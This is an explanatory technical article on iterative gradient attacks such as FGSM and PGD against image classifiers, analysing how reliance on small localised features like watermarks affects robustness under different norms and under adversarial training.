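# Iterative gradient attacks on image classifiers that rely on small localised features

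## How iterative gradient attacks work, and what it means to rely on a small feature

An iterative gradient attack tries to make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the image in many small steps, using the classifier's gradient to choose the direction of each step. If the attack succeeds, the result is an adversarial example, an image that usually looks unchanged to a person but that the classifier assigns to a different class. Researchers use these attacks to measure how far they can trust a classifier, and they also train classifiers on attacked images to make them more robust. Most of this work does not distinguish between parts of the image. But some classifiers rely largely on a small feature, such as a logo in a corner, and it is not obvious how this affects an attack.

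### From pixels to a gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one score per class, called a logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of h by w pixels as hw numbers between 0 and 1, and a colour image as 3hw numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

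The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image. It is usually cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is right and confident, and it grows without limit as p falls towards zero. Training involves calculating how the loss varies with the network's weights and adjusting the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss varies with each pixel value. These slopes form the gradient, written ∇ₓL. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss. One backward pass through the network yields all the entries, so anyone with full access to the network can get the gradient with little computation.

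### From one step to many

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct class, and ε the budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Their explanation of why this works so well uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixels and the average weight has size m, the attack shifts the total by ε · m · n. Each pixel's change may be too small to see, but the changes all shift the total in the same direction, and an image has many pixels. For a linear model, FGSM finds exactly the worst change within the budget. With ε at a quarter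 of the brightness range, it raised a linear model's error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s to 99%, up from 1.6%.

Neural networks are not linear, and a slope measured at the original image is a good guide only close to it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many short steps of size α and computed a fresh gradient after each. This is the Basic Iterative Method:

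x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the range an image can hold. The three authors moved each pixel by 1 per step, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and took just enough steps to reach the ε limit. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three authors, reported that the single-step FGSM produced errors on about 63–69% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while an iterative attack aimed at a chosen wrong class produced them on more than 99%.

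Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form, and the version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Π stands for projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, projection amounts to clipping, and the two methods are nearly the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats PGD's random starting point as the only difference between them and advises against counting them as two separate tests.

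A single PGD step is easiest to follow on one pixel. In this example, ε = 8 and α = 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, the settings Mądry and colleagues used to train networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The pixel's value was 100 in the original image and is now 107.

1. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image and finds, say, a slope of +0.0003 for this pixel.
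2. Taking the sign discards the size of the slope and leaves +1.
3. The step moves the pixel up by 2, to 109.
4. That is 9 away from the original, so projection pulls the pixel back to 108.
5. Clipping to valid values changes nothing here. It would matter for a pale pixel that began at 252 and had reached 254: the step takes it to 256, which the budget permits but no image can hold, so clipping sets it to 255.

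The attacker then repeats the whole step from the new image.

### Starts, steps and targets

The formula leaves open several choices that affect the outcome. PGD usually begins at a random point inside the budget. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that the raw gradient at the original image is typically too small for efficient progress, which is one reason to start elsewhere and to use only the gradient's sign. Different starting points can also lead to different local maxima of the loss, so an attacker can run the attack from several and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues tested a network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits and found that it still classified 93.2% of images correctly after one run of 40 steps. The same network classified 89.3% correctly after 20 runs of 100 steps each.

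If the steps are too short, the attack never reaches the edge of the budget, and if they are too long, it jumps back and forth across the region it should search. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so running many steps is little evidence that an attack is strong. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, halves it whenever progress stalls, and resumes from the best image found so far. One check, from Carlini and colleagues, is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original run was too short.

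The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong class and lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. ImageNet contains several breeds of sled dog, and mistaking one for another is a minor error, so Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class that the network considered least likely. Evaluators also run targeted attacks against several classes in turn and count any success, which is thorough but slow. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured the difference on one CIFAR-10 network in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. An untargeted Auto-PGD attack left 70.3% of images correctly classified and took 272 seconds, while the targeted version left 67.3% and took 1,938 seconds. Their own untargeted variant, which switches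 from one loss function to another partway through, left 67.4% and took 275 seconds.

### Four ways to measure a change

An attack's budget limits how much it can change the image, as measured by one of four norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed, and the ℓ1 norm is the total size of the changes. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It falls between the others, since it penalises a large change to one pixel more than the same total change spread over many.

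Three changes to a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, show how far the measures can disagree:

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| A patch of 10 × 10 pixels by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| One pixel by 1, from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three changes have the same ℓ2 size. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 permits only the faint change to the whole image, and an ℓ0 limit of one pixel permits only the change to a single pixel. The choice of norm therefore matters a great deal when attacking a classifier that depends on a small region.

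The form of each step also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every pixel with a non-zero slope moves equally far. Under ℓ2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, so pixels with steeper slopes move further. If the total change exceeds the limit, projection scales it down proportionally. Under ℓ1, the steepest step changes only the pixel with the largest slope. *Mind the box* (2021) points out that this is too slow when steps are few, and practical ℓ1 attacks spread each step over a number of pixels with the largest slopes. For ℓ0, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes a method that uses gradients to pick the most effective pixel, alters it, and repeats until the class changes or the limit on changed pixels is reached.

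### Success rates and robust accuracy

Two numbers summarise most experiments. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images whose prediction the attack changes, and it depends on which images are counted. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack overturns 450 of those. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if only the 900 images that were originally right are counted. It is 55% by the formula in *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which defines robust accuracy as one minus the success rate. The 100 images that were originally wrong then count as successes that needed no change. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly, so two success rates may not be comparable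 even when the attacks are.

Robust accuracy measured this way is also only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may succeed on some of the images where this one failed. The measured value can be far above the true one under gradient masking, where the gradients mislead or vanish even though adversarial examples exist.

### Training against the attack

The same machinery can serve the defence. Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

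minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the allowed change δ to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and updates the weights using the results, and the next step runs a new attack on the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies the weight update if the inner part is solved exactly. PGD only approximates the solution, so the theorem does not strictly apply, and the case for the method is empirical. The result is a robust network, as opposed to a standard network, which is trained only on clean images.

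In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested a more recent network at the same budget and found 93.3% accuracy on clean images and 70.7% robust accuracy under a stronger attack. In an early observation relevant to small features, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of a network became markedly more localised when they trained it against FGSM on handwritten digits, but they did not pursue this.

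### What counts as a small feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that takes an image and returns a number. In a problem with two classes, a feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label on average. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the image. A feature can be called localised if its number depends only on a small, connected part of the image. A diffuse feature, such as a faint overall tint, depends slightly on nearly every part.

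Watermarks are the best-known example. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined an older type of classifier that recognised horses in a public collection of photographs. About one horse picture in five carried a source tag, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". A neural network tuned on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to its prediction. But neural networks can also learn to rely on watermarks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes one that uses watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons.

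A watermark is a spurious feature because it only correlates with the class in the training data. A lesion on a medical scan may be just as small, but it is a core feature because it defines the diagnosis, and a good classifier should depend on it. The extreme case is a single coloured pixel that experimenters plant at a known position in every training image of one class.

### Where the feature lies, what the attacker may touch, where the gradient is large

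These are separate facts about an attack, and discussions of small features easily run them together.

The experimenter sets which pixels an attack may change, but the location of the deciding feature depends on what the classifier has learned. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their own attack, which could alter every pixel a little, with one on face recognition that could alter only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames, but by a large amount. Neither limit shows which part of the image the classifier relies on. Akhtar and Mian describe a one-pixel attack that changed the answers of three networks on 71% of the tested images. This result does not show that the networks relied on single pixels, because the search, which used no gradients, could choose a new position for every image, and changing a pixel can alter a classification even if the original classification did not depend on that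 pixel.

The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in the image, which Lapuschkin and colleagues distinguish from an explanation of the output itself. In a linear classifier, the slope of the score at each pixel is that pixel's weight, which is the same for every image. A linear classifier that relies on a bright tag in the corner therefore has steep slopes there even when the corner is black and contributes nothing. The slope can also be zero at a feature that determines the decision. Suppose the "horse" score rises with the clarity of the tag up to a ceiling, and the tag in some picture is twice as clear as it needs to be. A small change to the tag then has no effect on the score, although erasing the tag would overturn the decision. Attribution maps are meant to score each pixel by how much it mattered, but some are little more than a picture of the gradient and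 so have the same problems. The finished attack doesn't reveal the feature either. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the sign function gives a pixel with a negligible slope the same size of step as the pixel that matters most, so the changes cover the whole image whatever the classifier relies on.

The product ε · m · n suggests that relying on a small feature should protect a classifier against faint changes. If only a hundred of an image's ten thousand pixels affect the score, an attacker limited to faint changes has only those hundred to work with. But an attacker who can completely repaint a few pixels only has to find the tag and erase it. Whether relying on a small region makes a classifier easier or harder to attack may therefore depend on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

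## Mathematical analysis: how a feature's size and contrast set the change an attacker needs

Anyone who knows a linear classifier's weights can calculate exactly how large a change an attacker needs. If the classifier relies on a single feature, the size of that change depends on how many pixels the feature covers and on its contrast, which is how far each of those pixels is from the value at which it would favour neither class.

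### How far a budget can push the score

Suppose there are two classes and the classifier computes a score s(x) = w · x + b, where w contains one weight per pixel and b is a constant. It picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An attacker who adds a change δ to the image shifts the score by w · δ. If the score starts out positive, the attacker wants the largest possible fall, and the way to get it depends on the limit:

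- Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁.
- Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, and the score falls by ε‖w‖₂.
- Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker spends the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight, and the score falls by ε‖w‖∞, which is ε times that weight.

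The norm of the weights that appears in each case is the dual of the norm that limits the change. Hölder's inequality covers all three:

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p,  where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Some choice of δ always makes the two sides equal. A budget of ε therefore lowers the score by at most ε‖w‖_q, and the prediction flips once ε exceeds

ε* = |s(x)| / ‖w‖_q

Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives this ratio as the exact distance from an image to a linear classifier's decision boundary. The formula ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, a requirement that can only make the attack harder. The ℓ0 limit needs separate treatment because it restricts how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

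### Size matters in some norms and not in others

Now let the classifier use only k pixels, all with weights of the same size m, and let each pixel have contrast c in favour of the correct class. Each one adds mc to the score, so the total is mck. Dividing by the dual norm gives the change at which the score reaches zero:

| Limit on the change | Dual norm of the weights | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
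| ℓ∞ | mk | c |
| ℓ2 | m√k | c√k |
| ℓ1 | m | ck |

The size of the weights cancels out in every case, since doubling them doubles both the score and the amount by which an attacker can reduce it. In ℓ∞ the number of pixels cancels as well. An attacker needs the same budget for a feature of ten pixels as for one of ten thousand with the same contrast, because every extra pixel that supports the prediction is also an extra pixel the attacker can change.

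An attacker who has only a hundred useful pixels can shift the score less, as the product ε · m · n implies, but the score is also smaller to begin with. Relying on a small feature protects a classifier against faint changes only if that feature has a higher contrast than the alternatives. When the change is measured in ℓ2 or ℓ1 instead, a small feature is easier to erase than a large one of the same contrast.

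A similar result holds for noisy data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) analyses two classes that each form a Gaussian cloud, and finds that an attacker can erase any feature smaller than the attacker's budget, so which features are worth using depends on the size of that budget.

### A white square and a faint tint

In this example, a grey image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, with brightness from 0 to 1 and a neutral value of 0.5. An 8 by 8 pixel square is white, which gives it a contrast of 0.5. The other 50,112 pixels have a brightness of 0.52, a tint with a contrast of 0.02, or about five levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Both the square and the tint favour the correct class. The table gives the change that brings the score to zero for three linear classifiers.

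| Pixels that the classifier uses | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The square only | 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| The tint only | 0.02 | 4.48 | 1,002 | 1,928 |
| All pixels, equally weighted | 0.021 | 4.62 | 1,034 | 1,930 |

The first three columns follow from the formulas. For the square, c√k is 0.5 × 8 = 4 and ck is 0.5 × 64 = 32. In ℓ0, the attacker can turn a white pixel black, which removes its support for one class and adds the same amount for the other, so blackening half of the square is enough. A tint pixel can drop by only 0.52, so the attacker needs to change 1,928 pixels.

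In ℓ∞, the budget a feature withstands depends on its contrast, so the square withstands a budget 25 times as large as the tint does. In ℓ1, the tint withstands 31 times as much as the square. In ℓ2, the two budgets are nearly equal, with the tint's slightly larger. The tint covers 783 times as many pixels, and the square root of 783, about 28, slightly more than makes up for its lower contrast.

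At a typical ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can overturn the classifier that uses the tint but not the one that uses the square. To compare limits across norms, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, multiply the ℓ∞ limit by d^(1/p), where d is the number of pixels, which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. For this image, 8/255 then corresponds to about 7.0 in ℓ2 and 1,574 in ℓ1. Either is more than enough to erase the square, because these norms let the attacker concentrate the whole change there.

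### Why one strong feature gives little protection

The last row of the table describes a classifier that uses the square and the tint together. One might expect the square to hold the prediction in place once the tint has gone, but the classifier fails at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.021, almost as early as if the square were absent. The reason is that the ℓ∞ threshold is an average of the contrasts, weighted by the size of each pixel's weight:

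ε* = Σ|wᵢ|cᵢ / Σ|wᵢ|

The square supplies 64 of the 50,176 pixels, so it has little effect on the average. An attacker with slightly more budget than is needed to neutralise the tint can turn it into evidence for the other class, and the sum of that evidence outweighs the square. To withstand a budget of 8/255, the classifier would have to weight each pixel of the square about 19 times as heavily as a pixel of the tint. Raising the threshold to 0.26, halfway between the two contrasts, would require a factor of 783.

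The best weights therefore depend on the norm. In ℓ∞ the tint should get no weight, and in ℓ1 all pixels should get equal weight. In ℓ2 the best weights are proportional to the contrasts, which raises the threshold to 6.0, higher than with either feature alone. No linear classifier can exceed this threshold on this image if the other class is the same image with its contrasts reversed, so that it has a black square and a slightly dark tint. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves more generally that any accurate linear classifier is easy to attack if the average images of the two classes lie close together in ℓ2.

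Faint features are nevertheless useful in ordinary training, as an example from Zhao shows. One feature agrees with the label most of the time, and many others are noisy, each with a mean of only η in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. If η is 0.02, a guess based on one noisy feature is right 50.8% of the time, but a guess based on the sum of 50,112 independent ones is wrong only about four times in a million. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts each of them by 0.02 against the label makes that guess right only half the time, and a shift of 0.04 makes it wrong almost every time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy therefore gains a lot from such features, while adversarial training should, in theory, discourage their use.

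### What carries over to deep networks

In a deep network, the gradient can play the part of the weights as long as the change is small:

max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖_q

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that this is exact only for infinitesimal changes. In their experiments, however, average gradient norms still tracked vulnerability closely, and penalising large gradients also helped against iterative attacks.

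Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also revised the estimate by Goodfellow and colleagues that an attack's strength grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. Designers usually give a network smaller initial weights when it has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√n, so the attack's strength should grow only as √n. They proved this for untrained networks of most common designs, and found that the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training but faded when they penalised gradients more heavily. Networks thus tend to start with their sensitivity spread over the whole image, and any reliance on a small patch has to be learned.

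The thresholds c, c√k and ck do not carry over in the same way, because they describe how far the image must move before the prediction flips, and the gradient may change completely over that distance. Where a score has reached its ceiling, as in the example of the horse and its tag, the gradient is zero and the local formula wrongly predicts that no budget is large enough. A guarantee requires a bound on the slope throughout the region the attacker can reach. If the correct class leads every other class by more than ε times this bound, no allowed change can flip the prediction. These bounds are usually conservative, as Zhao notes, and may fail to certify a robust network.

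### Dense and sparse classifiers compared

If concentrating the weights on fewer pixels helps in ℓ∞, sparse classifiers should be more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than dense ones. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, reported such a benefit when they added a sparsifying step before a linear classifier of handwritten digits. A more recent comparison uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises an image by a limited number of weighted sums of pixels, called components. The weights are chosen to capture as much of the variation among the training images as possible. Ordinary PCA gives weight to nearly every pixel, while sparse PCA forces most weights to zero.

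Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, trained the same small network on the output of each method. They used 100 to 200 components and kept about 5% of the weights in each sparse component. The images were MNIST handwritten digits and greyscale airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. The dense and sparse classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean images.

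The attacks were FGSM, 40 steps of PGD from a random start, 20 steps of a variant that adds momentum to the gradient, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and alters randomly chosen squares of the image. Budgets ran from 0.01 to 0.20. The ℓ∞ results agree with the prediction. On the digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 reduced the dense classifier's accuracy to below 80%, while the sparse one stayed above 95%. At 0.2, the sparse classifier was about 70% accurate and the dense one was near chance. The gap was wider under the two iterative attacks. It was narrower under Square Attack, but the sparse classifier was still more accurate, so misleading gradients are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

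Steunou and colleagues explain the advantage of sparse components through the dual norm. A linear classifier applied to the components has effective pixel weights Wᵀu, where W contains the components and u the classifier's weights on them. The ℓ∞ threshold is then the score margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁. A component of length 1 that spreads its weight evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit has an ℓ1 norm of 28. If it spreads its weight evenly over only 5% of those pixels, the norm is about 6. The threshold rises only if the margin does not shrink by as large a factor as the norm. The theory does not guarantee this, but Steunou and colleagues report that margins remained competitive in practice.

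They also found an advantage in ℓ2, clearer on the photographs than on the digits, and attribute it to the same mechanism. That explanation is less convincing for ℓ2, because every component in their formulation has length 1, whether dense or sparse. The total squared weight is therefore the same, and sparsity alone gives no reason to expect a smaller ℓ2 norm.

An earlier experiment shows the difference between the two norms more clearly. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, trained linear classifiers to tell 1s from 7s, then repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. As the linear analysis predicts, the sparser classifiers resisted ℓ∞ attacks better, but the average ℓ2 change needed to flip a prediction did not grow. After the first round, it fell slightly from 2.010 to 2.001.

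Deep networks behaved differently. They became more robust in both norms as Guo and colleagues pruned them, until the pruning went too far. Fooling one small digit network that had lost 99% of its connections took an average ℓ2 change of only 1.74, compared with 2.72 for the original, and the pruned network was also less robust to FGSM. The ℓ2 advantage that Steunou and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from the non-linear network behind the components. However, the ℓ∞ attacks that Guo and colleagues used were all single-step, and deleting connections inside a network does not necessarily make it ignore any pixels.

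The 5% of pixels that a sparse component uses can also be scattered across the image, and each component can use different ones. With 100 to 200 components, the average pixel belongs to 5 to 10 of them, so the classifier as a whole may still use the entire image. The comparison is good evidence that sparser weights help in ℓ∞, but a classifier that depends on a single mark is a more extreme case.

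### When erasing the feature changes the right answer

This analysis treats a flipped prediction as a failure of the classifier. That is reasonable when the feature is spurious, such as a watermark. But if the feature is the only bird in the photograph, an attacker who paints over it has changed the correct answer, and a classifier that still predicts "bird" is wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use the term "invariance adversarial example" for an image altered so that its true class changes but the classifier's prediction does not. In two ImageNet photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size was imperceptible. A classifier therefore cannot both resist every change of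 this size and notice the pineapple. They argue that this conflict must arise in any collection of images that contains small objects, because a small ℓ2 change is enough to cover a small object.

Greying out the white square takes an ℓ2 change of 4, and turning it into a black square, which is evidence for the other class, takes 8. A change of 8 spread evenly over the image would move each pixel by only 0.036. If the square defines the class, a classifier that withstands every ℓ2 change of 8 must misclassify one of the two images, because it gives them the same label. The problem is less acute in ℓ∞, where a budget of 8/255 is too small to hide the white square, but a faint lesion whose contrast is below the budget could still disappear.

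To test whether robust networks make this error, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as a different digit. Their automated ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, where success meant that at least 70% of the human judges agreed on the new label. The successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. An ordinary network gave the new human label to 80% of the successfully altered images, while five networks designed to resist attacks each gave it to only 27–58%.

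A certified network did even worse on images that one of the team had edited by hand. Its designers had proved that it would keep its correct prediction on at least 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. The edits stayed within that limit, and the network agreed with the human judges on 12% of the edited images. The proof is valid, but black and white pixels are each 0.5 from mid-grey, so a change of 0.4 is large enough to redraw a digit.

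Training can produce such a network without ruining its test accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which one feature, with a value of +0.5 or −0.5, defines the class. A second feature, with a value of +1 or −1, usually agrees with it in the collected data. A classifier that must withstand an ℓ∞ change of 0.99 can use only the second feature. It ignores changes to the feature that defines the class, but it still scores well on the test set because the two features seldom disagree there.

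Later work found the same problem in photographs, at the commonly used ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked the most robust CIFAR-10 network then available. The attack fooled it on 2,629 of 10,000 images, and in 727 of those the original class no longer fairly described the picture. The team estimated that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, but the exact figure is uncertain because the only participants were three of its own members. The study does not single out small objects, but it does mean that part of the gap between measured robust accuracy and 100% comes from images that no longer match their labels.

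A network can also be too insensitive to image changes even without adversarial training. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by moving an image at least a set distance from the original while keeping the loss for the correct class low. At an ℓ2 distance of 16, a CIFAR-10 network kept its original prediction on every image, but a second, independently trained network recognised fewer than half of them. Adversarial training did not prevent this. These changes are much larger than usual attacks allow, and they destroy the object instead of replacing it, so they do not directly test the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

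One of the two main proposals for dealing with that trade-off is to train on both kinds of adversarial example. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both if the training combines them from the start instead of using them in turn. People labelled the altered images for that study, because the algorithm from earlier work often got the labels wrong.

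The other option is to replace the norm with a better measure of change. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task, so a perfect measure is out of reach. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) offers an approximation that scores a change by how closely it points in directions that would eventually alter the true class. On ImageNet, this measure gives blur, noise and compression low scores even when their norm is large, and excludes changes that alter the true class.

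## Adversarial training and spurious features: theory and tests on large networks

The best weights for a linear classifier depend on the attacker's norm, and adversarial training fits a network's weights to one particular attacker. It can therefore change which features the network relies on. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argued in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training often increases reliance on spurious features. Several researchers had previously argued that adversarial examples exist because networks rely on such features, which suggests that adversarial training should reduce this reliance.

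### A regression model with core and spurious features

Their theoretical model is a linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. The input X is a list of features with a joint Gaussian distribution, mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The number to predict is

Y = ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ + W

Here ⟨X, θ⟩ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and W is Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². The true weights θ_opt are non-zero only for the core features. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information about Y once the core features are known. With unlimited data, ordinary training therefore finds θ_opt and gives the spurious features no weight.

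Adversarial training instead minimises the average worst-case squared error under an ℓp budget of ε:

L(θ) = average of [ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² ]

Moayeri and colleagues turn this into an explicit formula in three steps:

1. Let e = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error without an attack. A change δ shifts the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, the budget times the dual norm of the weights. The attacker pushes the prediction further from Y, so the worst squared error is (|e| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
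2. Multiplying this out gives e² + 2ε‖θ‖_q|e| + ε²‖θ‖_q².
3. The error e is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_θ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀΣ(θ − θ_opt) + σ_w². The average of e² is therefore σ_θ², and the average of |e| is √(2/π) · σ_θ, or about 0.8σ_θ.

The result is

L(θ) = σ_θ² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖_q σ_θ + ε²‖θ‖_q²

The first term is the ordinary squared error, which is smallest at θ_opt. The other two terms penalise large weights. The function is convex, so a computer can reliably find its minimum, where the spurious features may have nonzero weight.

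### Why the norm matters

Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game between the model and the attacker. If the model uses only the core features, the attacker uses the whole budget to perturb them. The untouched spurious features are then worth using, even though they are normally less informative. If the model uses only the spurious features, the attacker perturbs those instead, and the core features become worth using again. In equilibrium the model uses both, and it relies more on the spurious features as the budget grows.

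This argument assumes that the attacker has to divide the budget among the features, as it does under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so the model gains nothing by using more features unless a spurious feature has a larger scale than the core features, meaning that its values vary more widely. A change of ε that ruins a core feature may then barely affect the spurious one.

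The penalty on the weights leads to the same conclusion and makes the condition exact in a simple case. Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and the two are positively correlated. The penalty shrinks the core weight below its true value, and the model can recover part of the loss by giving some weight to the spurious feature. The cost of doing so depends on the dual norm:

- Under ℓ1, the penalty depends only on the largest weight, so a smaller weight on the spurious feature is free.
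- Under ℓ2, the penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, so the first small amount of weight costs almost nothing.
- Under ℓ∞, the penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, so a unit of weight costs the same on either feature. The spurious feature gets some weight only if r · s > 1, where r is the correlation and s is the scale of the spurious feature divided by that of the core feature.

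In numerical examples with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues measured the share of the total squared weight that fell on the spurious ones. This share rose with the budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2. With a large ℓ1 budget, it levelled off at the fraction of features that were spurious, because penalising the largest weight pushes all the weights towards the same size. Under ℓ∞, the model came to rely on the spurious features once the team had scaled them up enough.

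They then disturbed the relationship between the spurious and core features at test time and compared a model trained on all the features with one trained only on the core features. The model trained on all the features was consistently more vulnerable to the disturbance. On undisturbed data, neither model was always better.

The standard model gives the spurious features zero weight, so adversarial training can only increase their weight or leave it at zero. The analysis therefore can't show when adversarial training would reduce an existing reliance on them. Moayeri and colleagues also note that they assume data is unlimited and the core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input.

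### What the model implies for a small, bright mark

The features in the model are abstract coordinates, not image regions, so applying this to a mark in an image is an inference. A mark consists of many pixels, so its effective scale is the size of the change an attacker needs to erase it. For a mark of k pixels with contrast c, this is c under ℓ∞, c√k under ℓ2 and ck under ℓ1.

In the earlier example of the white square and the faint tint, suppose the tint is the core feature and the square is spurious. Under ℓ∞, the square's scale is 25 times that of the tint, so the square gets some weight if its correlation is above 0.04. Under ℓ2, the two scales are nearly equal, so both features would get weight if they are well correlated. With a large ℓ1 budget, the model would weight every pixel about equally, so the tiny square would have little influence.

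ℓ∞ training is therefore the most likely to increase reliance on a small, high-contrast mark, although the general theory predicts the least trouble for that norm. If the mark is fainter than the core feature, the same reasoning predicts that an ℓ∞-trained network will not rely on it.

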